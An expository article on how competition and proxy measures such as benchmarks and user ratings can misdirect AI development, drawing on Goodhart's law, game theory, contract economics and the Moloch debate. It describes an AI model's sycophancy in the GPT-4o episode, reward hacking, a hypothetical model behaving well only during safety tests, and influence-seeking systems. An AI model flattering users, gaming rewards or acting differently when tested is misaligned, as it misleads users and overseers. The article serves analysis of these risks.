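# Competitive pressure and proxy optimisation in AI development

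## What are proxies, races and multipolar traps?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete for customers, investors and prestige, and outsiders judge them mostly by benchmark rankings, user numbers, revenue and release dates. Each of these is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure, such as how useful or safe a system is. Proxy optimisation means trying to improve a proxy. The worry is that competition can improve the proxies while the things they stand for stay the same or get worse, and that no developer can stop this alone.

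A small example is the update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of how the update came to be released. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. Those ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

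Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the model on the basis of the test and trial results. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, described the company's goal for ChatGPT as helping people explore ideas and make decisions. Users' approval was the proxy for that help, and in this case it was misleading.

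OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause. The company's account also does not attribute the problem to competition, so while it is good evidence that a proxy can mislead a developer, it is not evidence that rivalry led OpenAI to follow the proxy.

### Goals, rewards and alignment

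Training adjusts a model so that its outputs change in a chosen direction. In OpenAI's account of the usual sequence for a chatbot, the company takes a base model that has already learned from a large body of data, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses, the company rates them using a set of signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating is called the reward. Deployment is the release of the resulting model to users. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

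Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly defines aligned systems as those that act as their users or designers intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses *r\** for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and *r̃* for the proxy reward that developers build from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks two outputs differently from the true objective, for example by scoring a flattering answer above a frank and better one. Early in training this hardly matters because outputs with high reward are mostly good ones too. Reward hacking begins when further training shifts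 the model towards outputs that score high on *r̃* but do worse on *r\**.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general version of this problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom in 1975. He claimed that a pattern that is reliable in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about university audits in 1997.

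In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the law can apply. In their basic set-up, someone cares about a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on *M*. This is a simple case of selection pressure, meaning any process (training, purchase, copying) that keeps some behaviours or systems and discards others according to results.

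Noise alone is enough to cause the regressional kind. Suppose *M* equals *G* plus a random error. Anything that scores very high on *M* probably has a high *G* and probably also got lucky. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally widely, models that score ten points above the mean are, on average, only five points above the mean in quality. A developer that tests fifty versions of a model on one benchmark and ships the top scorer has therefore selected partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest kind to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it.

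Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is too strong for the instrument. In AI, a chatbot trained for a long time against a program that has learned to predict human ratings can start giving strange answers that no rater saw, and the predicted ratings for those answers mean very little. This problem is harder to anticipate than plain noise because the measure may work well until it fails.

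In the causal kind, something makes the proxy and the goal rise together, but the optimiser raises the proxy without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward program may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial kind involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI model that could recognise safety tests, and behaved well only during them, would be doing something similar. The 2022 paper left this kind out of its results, on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and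 Society* (2026) comes closer to it, studying models that, after training by reward, exploit gaps in regulations without being told to, because that raises their reward.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. When the only problem is normally distributed noise, the top scorer is still the best bet, though its score is inflated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this precise, using the same model of a goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the law is very weak. But if very large errors are common enough (if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has), then among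 the top scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. For example, if leaked test answers greatly raise a few models' scores, those models fill the top of the table, and a buyer would do better to choose one ranked lower.

For companies that compete on public measures the adversarial kind probably matters most, since every one of them knows what the measure is.

### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

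Proxies explain how a developer can aim at the wrong thing, but not why a developer that sees the problem would carry on anyway. The literature uses game theory to explain that. Two developers, A and B, can each either be careful, say by finishing safety tests before release, or rush. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. Which of the two games they are playing depends only on the order of the numbers.

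The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. So A rushes in either case. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

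The second is a stag hunt, which some authors call a trust dilemma. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each side does best to be careful if its rival is careful (4 against 3), and still does best to rush if its rival rushes (2 against 1). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both sides are careful, and in the other, both rush. The prisoner's dilemma has only the equilibrium where both rush.

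Trusting B can change A's best choice in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Rushing is therefore always worth one point more, even if A is certain that B will be careful. In the stag hunt, care is worth 1 + 3*p* and rushing is worth 2 + *p*, so care is better whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

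Trust doesn't have to be complete, either. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that each side needs less confidence in the other as the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one widens. If mutual care in the table were worth 8 instead of 4, A would need only a one-in-six chance that B is careful. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

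In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone don't help, because a player who has confirmed that the other is careful still gains by rushing. The payoffs have to change. A two-point fine for rushing would be enough, because a rusher would then get 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, while a careful developer would get 3 and 1. Rivals who play repeatedly may also keep each other careful by threatening to retaliate, which isn't possible in a single round.

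It matters which game AI developers are playing, and researchers disagree about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it. Once they account for the risks of a race and their doubts that the winner would dominate the losers, racing against a rival who holds back is no better than holding back too (the payoff is 3 either way). Katzke and Futerman argue outright that the game is a stag hunt, because war or loss of control over a superintelligent system would be ruinous for the winner as well.

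A third possibility is what game theorists call a deadlock, in which two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs in each round (2 each against 1 each). The game becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, once the accumulated chance of disaster from unsafe play exceeds about 13 per cent.

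Katzke and Futerman write about states, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly do too. The stag hunt may not apply to companies. A state that fears for its survival has reason to take the full harm of a catastrophe into account. A company mostly fears losing customers this year, and others would bear much of the harm from a disaster, so its payoffs move back towards those in the first table.

### Traps, and who is in them

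A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competing actors each do what benefits them individually, all end up worse off, and none can escape by acting alone. The blogger Scott Alexander called the forces behind such traps Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The *Moloch* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their peers do. The total grant money stays the same, so they all lose research time without any overall gain in funding, and anyone who stops soon loses out to someone who hasn't. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to cheat.

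That last detail makes the scientists' case a prisoner's dilemma. But the definition also fits two players stuck at the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, who could escape with just a believable promise. So knowing that a situation is a trap isn't enough to know how hard it is to escape.

A race to the bottom is one way competitors can end up in a multipolar trap. They lower a standard step by step, each because the others have lowered it or may do so. For example, one developer might cut its pre-release testing from eight weeks to six. A rival then cuts its own to five, and within a year or two neither tests for more than a few days, although both would have preferred to stay at eight weeks.

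Four kinds of actor can be in this position. Developers compete for users, money and rank. States compete for military and economic advantage, and may push their own developers forward to get it. Firms that deploy AI compete on cost and speed, which can lead them to hand over decisions they would rather have kept. AI systems also compete, in the limited sense that developers and customers keep some and drop others. The systems need no awareness or ambition for this, just as strains of wheat need none to compete.

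### Three separate claims

Discussions of AI competition often run three claims together:

1. Rivalry makes developers chase proxies.
2. Rivalry makes developers trade safety for rank.
3. Selection makes AI systems themselves pursue influence.

The first claim, about misdirected effort, should apply more strongly when competition is more intense, meaning that a small lead on the rewarded measure brings a larger gain in market share or rank. This claim can be true even if the second is not. For example, rivals might tune their chatbots to please voters on a public leaderboard but still run all the safety tests they ran before. Their products would then be worse than they could be, but not more dangerous.

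The second claim can hold without the first. If a benchmark measured usefulness perfectly, nobody could game it, but developers might still skip safety tests to reach the top sooner. They would be giving up caution, which a better measure of usefulness would not restore.

The third claim doesn't require rival companies. A single developer with no competitors still trains many models and keeps the ones that score well. Some of those models may seek influence, meaning that they act to gain or keep their own effect on events, whatever task they were given. If they happen to score well, the developer will keep them. The same process might instead favour fitness-seeking, which is the pursuit of whatever gets a behaviour selected, such as reward or a high evaluation score. Or it might produce systems that simply do the task. The outcome depends on training, so we can't determine it from how companies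 behave towards one another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about the five routes to AI catastrophe they list, which include takeover by misaligned systems, war to stop a rival's project, and a gradual slide into dependence on AI. The routes rest on substantially different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Likewise, evidence for one claim may do little to support another. Proof that a company tuned its model to a leaderboard, for example, would support the first claim but barely change the case for the third.

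## Why does rivalry strengthen the pull of a proxy?

A developer without competitors can still over-optimise a measure, since it may mistake the measure for the goal or train a model against it for too long. Rivalry raises the reward for doing well on the measure, and it means that a developer that eases off can fall behind, even if it eases off because it sees the harm. Economists worked out much of this by studying how people are paid.

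### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Because the tests cover basic skills, critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers paid piece rates (payment per item made) may produce more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines they share.

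In the main version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, only one of which is measured. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so extra time on one task makes extra time on the other more burdensome. Any bonus then leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured task, because the other earns them nothing. On a fixed wage alone, the worker is willing to put in some effort and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible split.

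Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but care over details and helpful advice are not. If the job is worthless without some of that care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes in the builder's effort. In the more general version, the best bonus shrinks gradually as the tasks compete more for the worker's attention, and it can grow if doing one task makes the other easier. Strong incentives for one task therefore become less desirable as the other tasks become harder to measure.

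They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks for strong incentives and another does the rest for a steady wage. An AI company could do something similar by making one team responsible for benchmark scores and another for safety testing. That would protect the safety testers from the pull of the benchmark, but it wouldn't protect their budget if customers and investors reward the company as a whole for its benchmark rank.

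A company in a market is in the worker's position, except that it has no employer. An employer who sees teachers drilling for the test can go back to paying a flat salary, but no one sets the terms on which thousands of customers and investors reward AI developers.

### Bidding for talent

Even an employer who understands all this may be unable to keep bonuses low if other employers want the same staff. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) starts from the same two kinds of task. The measured one might be sales or short-term revenue. The unmeasured one covers teamwork and long-term investment, and workers do it only because they care about it. The paper also assumes that some workers are more talented at the measured task and that employers can't see who they are.

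A contract with a large bonus and a smaller salary appeals more to talented workers, who will earn more of the bonus. Employers can therefore make the bonus larger to attract talented workers and discourage others from taking the same contract. When many employers do this, the bonus for talented workers rises above the efficient level, and those workers neglect the unmeasured task.

Illustrative numbers in their model show how large the shift can be. Suppose that a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, a quarter of workers are talented, and talent adds one sixth of a unit to measured output. Suppose also that the workers' own liking for the unmeasured task and the degree to which each task makes the other more tiring are both 0.5. The efficient bonus then pays workers half of their measured output, and they put equal effort, 0.33, into each task. Competing employers offer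 talented workers three quarters instead, so these workers double their effort on the measured task to 0.67 and halve their effort on the unmeasured one to 0.17.

Too little competition is also inefficient. A single employer worries about overpaying talented workers, who could pass as ordinary ones and take the ordinary contract. To make that contract less tempting, the employer cuts its bonus to 46 per cent in this example, below the efficient level of 50. The loss from competition is twelve times the loss from a single employer here, but it would be the smaller of the two if the unmeasured task mattered little. Welfare rises as competition grows from a low level, peaks, and then falls.

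In the model, full competition is efficient when every task is measured, so the damage comes from rivalry and poor measurement together. Capping bonuses at the efficient level restores the best outcome in the simple version of the model, but it can make things worse if employers switch to less efficient rewards, such as time off for private consulting.

This theory of pay applies fairly directly to AI companies that bid for researchers and reward them for measurable results. It is only an analogy for companies competing over customers, because customers don't offer a developer a choice of contracts.

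### A worked contest

The following example, which is an illustration and not an estimate of anything, deals with competition for customers directly. Each of *n* developers has one unit of effort. It spends *x* on the proxy, say on tuning its model to a benchmark, and 1 − *x* on real quality, which brings it *a* per unit. The market is worth *V* in total. Each developer's share of it is its own *x^r* divided by the sum of everyone's *x^r*, so its payoff is

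*V* × share + *a*(1 − *x*).

The exponent *r* is the intensity of competition. If one of two developers puts 10 per cent more effort into the proxy than its rival, it gets 51.2 per cent of the market when *r* is 0.5 and 54.8 per cent when *r* is 2.

A developer keeps adding proxy effort until the next bit of market share is worth exactly what it gives up in quality. Writing *S* for the sum of everyone's *x^r*, this means

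*V r x*^(*r* − 1) (*S* − *x^r*) / *S*² = *a*.

If all developers choose the same *x*, then *S* = *n x^r*, and the condition simplifies to

*x\** = *r V* (*n* − 1) / (*a n*²).

With two developers and *V* = *a* = 1, the results are:

| *r* | Share from 10 per cent more proxy effort | *x\** | Payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 0.125 | 1.375 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

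If neither developer chased the proxy and they split the market equally, each would get 1.5. They also split it equally in every row of the table, so each developer's proxy effort only cancels out the other's.

A developer that holds back alone does worse. When *r* is 1, if it cuts its proxy effort from 0.25 to 0.125, its share falls to a third and its payoff falls from 1.25 to 1.21. If both developers made the same cut, each would get 1.375. Trust wouldn't solve this, because a developer that was certain its rival would put no effort into the proxy could take the whole market with a tiny effort. In this respect the contest resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt.

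At *r* = 2, each developer gets 1 whether it keeps competing or gives up the market and works only on quality. Above that value, the formula no longer applies to two developers, because each would get more by dropping out than by matching its rival.

More rivals and fiercer rivalry have different effects. If a third developer joins when *r* is 1, each developer's *x* falls from 0.25 to 0.222, because each is now competing for a smaller share. Total proxy effort rises from 0.5 to 0.667. Each product therefore gets slightly better, while the industry as a whole wastes more effort. But if having three options also made customers rely more on rankings, raising *r* to 1.5, each developer would devote 0.333 to the proxy and the products would get worse.

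Even if work on a benchmark usually improves the model somewhat, two developers with *r* at 1 benefit only when more than three quarters of the effort spent on the proxy also counts as real quality. Suppose that half of it does. Each developer then spends 0.5 on the proxy instead of 0.25, because moving effort to the proxy now sacrifices less real quality, and the payoff is still 1.25. Above three quarters, a better proxy raises the payoff because the developers have no more effort to move to it.

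The example is also biased against competition because it fixes total effort, so rivalry can't make anyone work harder. It doesn't show how large *r* is among real AI developers, which has to be estimated from evidence such as their behaviour on public leaderboards.

### Goals with parts left out

In the contest, each unit of neglected quality does the same amount of harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much harm neglect can do when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete goal. Their model has no rivals, only a person and a machine that acts on the person's behalf. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's goal includes only some of them.

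One example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The value of an outcome is the sum of these four quantities, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

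Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality, so it shifts resources towards them. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. The system keeps going because the sum of revenue and engagement quality is still rising, from 10 when the total peaks to 14.1 at the end. By then variety and well-being are at zero, so the total is also 14.1, below the initial 16.

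As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it a little and use what that frees up to raise an attribute in its goal. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may be harmless, since the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which fully optimising an incomplete goal is certain to be harmful. The person must want more of every attribute, and resources must be limited, so that raising some attributes far enough means lowering others. A large enough change in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Finally, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, full optimisation eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the goal mentions and however the machine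 pursues it. If the omitted attribute can fall without limit, so can the person's welfare.

The last condition is the one I would question first for AI companies.

For example, the law could require a minimum amount of safety testing, which rankings leave out. That would limit the damage even if the rankings didn't change. Developers also stop training at some point, whereas the theorem is about a machine that optimises its goal completely.

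A goal can also go wrong when nothing has been left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers rewards that a system learns from human choices. People choose some things for their own sake and others because they lead to something else, and the learned reward can blend the two. In the paper's formal example, even a slight blend produces severe misalignment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in a machine's goal to gaps in an employment contract, which can't list every case either, and concludes that better engineering alone won't close the machine's gaps. Workers partly fill the gaps in their contracts by avoiding what their community regards as wrong.

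Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could hold the omitted attributes constant, though that is hard when there are many and some are unknown. Or the person could keep revising the goal, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then, and switch the machine off when no revision helps. The second remedy reliably improves matters if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

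Rivalry makes the second remedy harder to use. A lone designer who was watching the total could stop the recommender at 20. A designer who stopped there while a competitor kept going would have lower revenue and engagement than the competitor, and might lose users or investors. Competitors in a hurry also leave less time to react between changes. And when the measure is a public ranking, no single developer can revise it.

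### When competitors copy the winners

In the account so far, each developer chooses its own mix of proxy and goal. Practices can also spread because the organisations that use them survive and others copy them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combines individual choice with this kind of spread in a computer simulation.

The simulation usually has 100 competitors. Each has some talent, a level of effort and a habitual way of working that lies between serving only the proxy and serving only the goal. In every round, the competitors adjust their effort, and then some of those with low proxy scores drop out. Newcomers replace them and copy the winners' habits with slight changes. Braganza measures competition by the fraction of competitors who count as losers, so at 0.9 only the top tenth are safe.

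In the first runs, work aimed purely at the proxy did about 70 per cent as much for the goal, so the proxy was imperfect but informative. No competitor cared about the goal for its own sake. After 100 rounds, results for the goal were best with competition at about 0.6. Below that, competitors made less effort and the simulation removed fewer of the untalented ones. Above it, many gave up, and those whose work mainly served the goal gave up first, even if they were highly talented. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners. When work aimed purely at the proxy did nothing for the goal, much weaker competition was best for the goal, but anyone looking only at the proxy would still have chosen 0.6.

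Braganza then gave the competitors some personal motivation to serve the goal and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. Their habits drifted towards the proxy but stopped short of serving it alone. Fiercer competition sped up the drift but had little effect on where it stopped, which depended on the quality of the proxy and the strength of personal motivation. Braganza calls the result lock-in, because it persists even though every competitor values the goal and knows how little it is contributing to that goal. The number of competitors mainly affected how much the results varied from run to run.

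This seems to conflict with the worked contest, where fiercer competition permanently raises proxy effort, but competition is a different quantity in each model. In the contest, it is how much market share a small lead brings, while in the simulation it is how many competitors are at risk of elimination. If the simulation is closer to the truth, weaker competition would leave more time to improve the measures but would not change the final outcome.

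The optimal competition level of 0.6 is probably the least transferable of these results. It depends on competitors who dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and who lose heart when they fall far behind. When Braganza used a linear response to success and a different rule for replacing losers, the peak at 0.6 disappeared, but competition still sped up the drift. He grants that the psychology of individuals may not describe companies. The effect of competition on the speed of drift is therefore a better guide to AI developers than the optimal level.

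### Can buyers keep developers honest?

All of this assumes that rewards follow the proxy. Defenders of competition can reply that customers care about quality and will leave a company that neglects it. In the worked contest, this would mean a larger *a*, since quality would bring in money directly. Doubling *a* halves the effort each developer spends on the proxy. If customers also paid less attention to rankings, *r* would fall, which would reduce that effort further.

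Rewarding speed is probably safe when buyers can check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodelling. They attribute this to commercial work being more standardised, which lets the client specify and monitor its quality.

Buyers who can judge a product's quality only by using it can still punish a seller for poor quality by not buying again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that this threat is strong enough only if the price is so far above cost that a seller who cheats loses more in future profits than it gains.

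Suppose a developer earns 10 a year above its costs from a customer, and could save 30 once by cutting quality in a way the customer would discover. If the interest rate is 10 per cent and the customer would otherwise stay for good, the future profits are worth 100, so the developer maintains quality. If half of all customers leave every year anyway to try a newer model, the expected future profits are worth only about 8, so the developer makes more by cutting quality.

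Intense competition can therefore weaken the incentive that is supposed to keep competing sellers honest. If rivals push prices down to cost, a seller has no future profits to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that the prices needed to keep sellers honest will generally be higher than those under perfect competition.

It also matters whether buyers ever learn how good a product is. Shapiro (1980), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, studied markets where buyers can't observe quality before they buy. This tempts sellers to reduce quality, but reputation gives them a reason not to. Rogerson (1981) allowed for buyers who misjudge a product even after using it, and a reputation based on mistaken judgements protects buyers less.

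AI products fall on both sides of this line. A software company can run two models on a few hundred of its own past bugs and see which one fixes more of them. Anyone can compare prices and speed. On tasks like these, a developer that chased benchmark scores at the expense of real ability would soon lose business. But a person who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong. Flattery is even harder for users to detect, since the small group who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it. Most buyers also miss rare failures. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 requests, a customer who makes 1,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

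Large customers can narrow this gap by testing products before they sign a contract, and independent testers can do the same for everyone else. Neither helps much when the harm falls on people who are not part of the sale. A company that buys a cheap and capable model may know that criminals can misuse the same model and still have no commercial reason to choose a safer one.

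## Does competition destroy whatever it does not reward?

Competition fails to punish some things, including harm to people who are not part of a sale. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) made the much broader claim that competition tends in the long run to destroy everything it doesn't reward.

Alexander begins with arrangements that persist even though everyone hates them. In an imaginary country, all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Each citizen obeys because they expect the others to enforce the rules, so the system persists without a dictator. Alexander admits that this example is contrived and then gives fourteen that are more familiar, including arms races, local governments that compete to attract businesses, and scientists who use poor methods.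 He thinks treating such a system as an agent called Moloch makes it easier to see that nobody is in charge of it.

### The argument in five steps

Alexander's general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several actors compete for something, X, such as profit, territory or votes.
2. An actor can get more X by giving up something else of value.
3. Those who make this trade prosper.
4. The rest must make the same trade or vanish. Afterwards everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off.
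5. The process repeats for every other value that someone can trade for X, until there is nothing left to trade.

For example, suppose coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes coffee drinkers ill, and neither customers nor regulators know. Growers who use it can undercut the others. A grower who would rather not poison anyone then has to use it too or go out of business, so customers' health can suffer even if the growers aren't greedy.

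Because the process repeats, people eventually lose everything they value that anyone can find a way to trade for a competitive advantage, not just one thing as in an ordinary multipolar trap.

### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed case is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms. In clean water, each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

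If *k* farms have no filter, each of those farms earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*:

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

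At first every farm has a filter. Then an owner called Steve disconnects his. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, a gain of $299 whatever the other farms do. His waste costs the other 999 farms $1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, so other owners disconnect too. Once more than 300 have done so, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone had a filter.

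When 400 farms have disconnected, Steve proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others gradually follow his example, and the pact collapses.

However, the farms that keep their filters don't start losing money until more than 700 others have disconnected theirs. For most of the decline, owners disconnect to increase their profit, and one who cared about the lake could keep the filter and accept a smaller profit. Alexander's conclusion about *every* value requires competition so harsh that nobody has anything to spare. His example of rats on an island comes closer to this. The first few rats live well and have time for art, but they multiply until food is scarce, and then only those that do nothing but compete survive.

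### What has held the process back

Alexander gives four reasons why the world isn't already in ruins, and he expects technology to weaken at least three of them.

Spare resources can protect things that competition does not reward. People who have more than they need to survive can spend time on music, philosophy and love, even if these don't help them compete. Alexander takes this idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present the "dream time". It could end if new competitors were easy to make. For example, Hanson has written about "ems", computer emulations of human minds, which could copy themselves until they had used up all the available hardware and each had barely enough to keep running.

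Physical limits also restrict what is worth sacrificing. A slave owner who works people to exhaustion gets less work out of them, so even a ruthless owner has some reason to let them rest. Alexander imagines owners overcoming this limit with stimulant drugs, cheap meal replacements and satellite tracking.

What wins also overlaps with what people value. Companies win partly by pleasing customers, and politicians partly by pleasing voters. But the pesticide example shows how easily this overlap can shrink, and automation can shrink it further, because a plantation that uses robots no longer has to offer human pickers anything.

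The last is coordination, by which Alexander means governments, guilds, friendships, traditions and social codes. He thinks technology could help coordination as well as harm it. He worries about inventions that make some activities impossible to control, such as untraceable markets for weapons, and about a superintelligent system with more power than everyone else combined, which wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

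The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander had been reading, imagined that this might lead to a society full of advanced technology but without a single conscious being, "a Disneyland with no children". To escape this, Alexander proposes a "gardener", an AI system that optimises for human values everywhere. He thinks protecting one country or region wouldn't be enough, because less scrupulous outsiders would eventually overrun it.

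### Why so much has survived

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that most of the ruin predicted in Alexander's cases hasn't happened. Poisons don't routinely end up in coffee. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Scientific methods have serious problems, but many scientists are working together to fix them.

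He argues that people who despair over Moloch are assuming something close to perfect competition. In economics, this means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and free entry. These conditions push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller can't afford any expense that its rivals avoid. Real markets are rarely like that, so most sellers can keep some of the things they value.

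This is a strong objection to the idea that every competitor must copy its rivals or fail. The market for the most capable AI models, for example, has few sellers and very high costs of entry, so a developer that tests its models for longer than its rivals won't necessarily go out of business. But it is a weaker objection to the fish-farm case. Steve was making $700 a month and could easily afford his filter, but he disconnected it to make more. A financially secure developer may cut its testing for the same reason.

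Mowshowitz also thinks that giving up what one values is hardly ever more efficient, so he suspects that people often do it to have others notice the sacrifice. He says he hasn't yet justified this suspicion. If he is right, some of the losses that Alexander attributes to competition come from a culture that admires sacrifice, and weaker competition might not prevent them.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a 2015 post on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón replies that Alexander portrays people as more selfish than they are. He suggests that much of the problem would go away if people were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. In the country of electric shocks, a family who trust one another could agree that the rules are absurd. They could then talk to trusted friends, who would talk to theirs, until nobody expected anyone to enforce the rules.

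Taken literally, 5 per cent concern for others wouldn't save the lake. An owner who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999. If he counted each dollar they lost as five cents of his own, he would value their loss at about $50 and still disconnect. He would have to count each dollar as 30 cents to keep the filter on.

Ricón also argues that most real dilemmas are repeated, and that people who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. Suppose all the owners on the lake use filters until someone disconnects, and then everyone disconnects for good. The first owner to disconnect earns $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month. He does better by keeping his filter connected if he values each month's profit at least 30 per cent as much as the previous month's, which is true of all but the most impatient owners.

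This arrangement is weak because the threat is hard to believe when there are 1,000 farms. Each of the others would give up $699 a month to punish someone who costs them $1, a loss they might not notice. Repeated dealings should work better among a handful of rivals who can watch one another closely.

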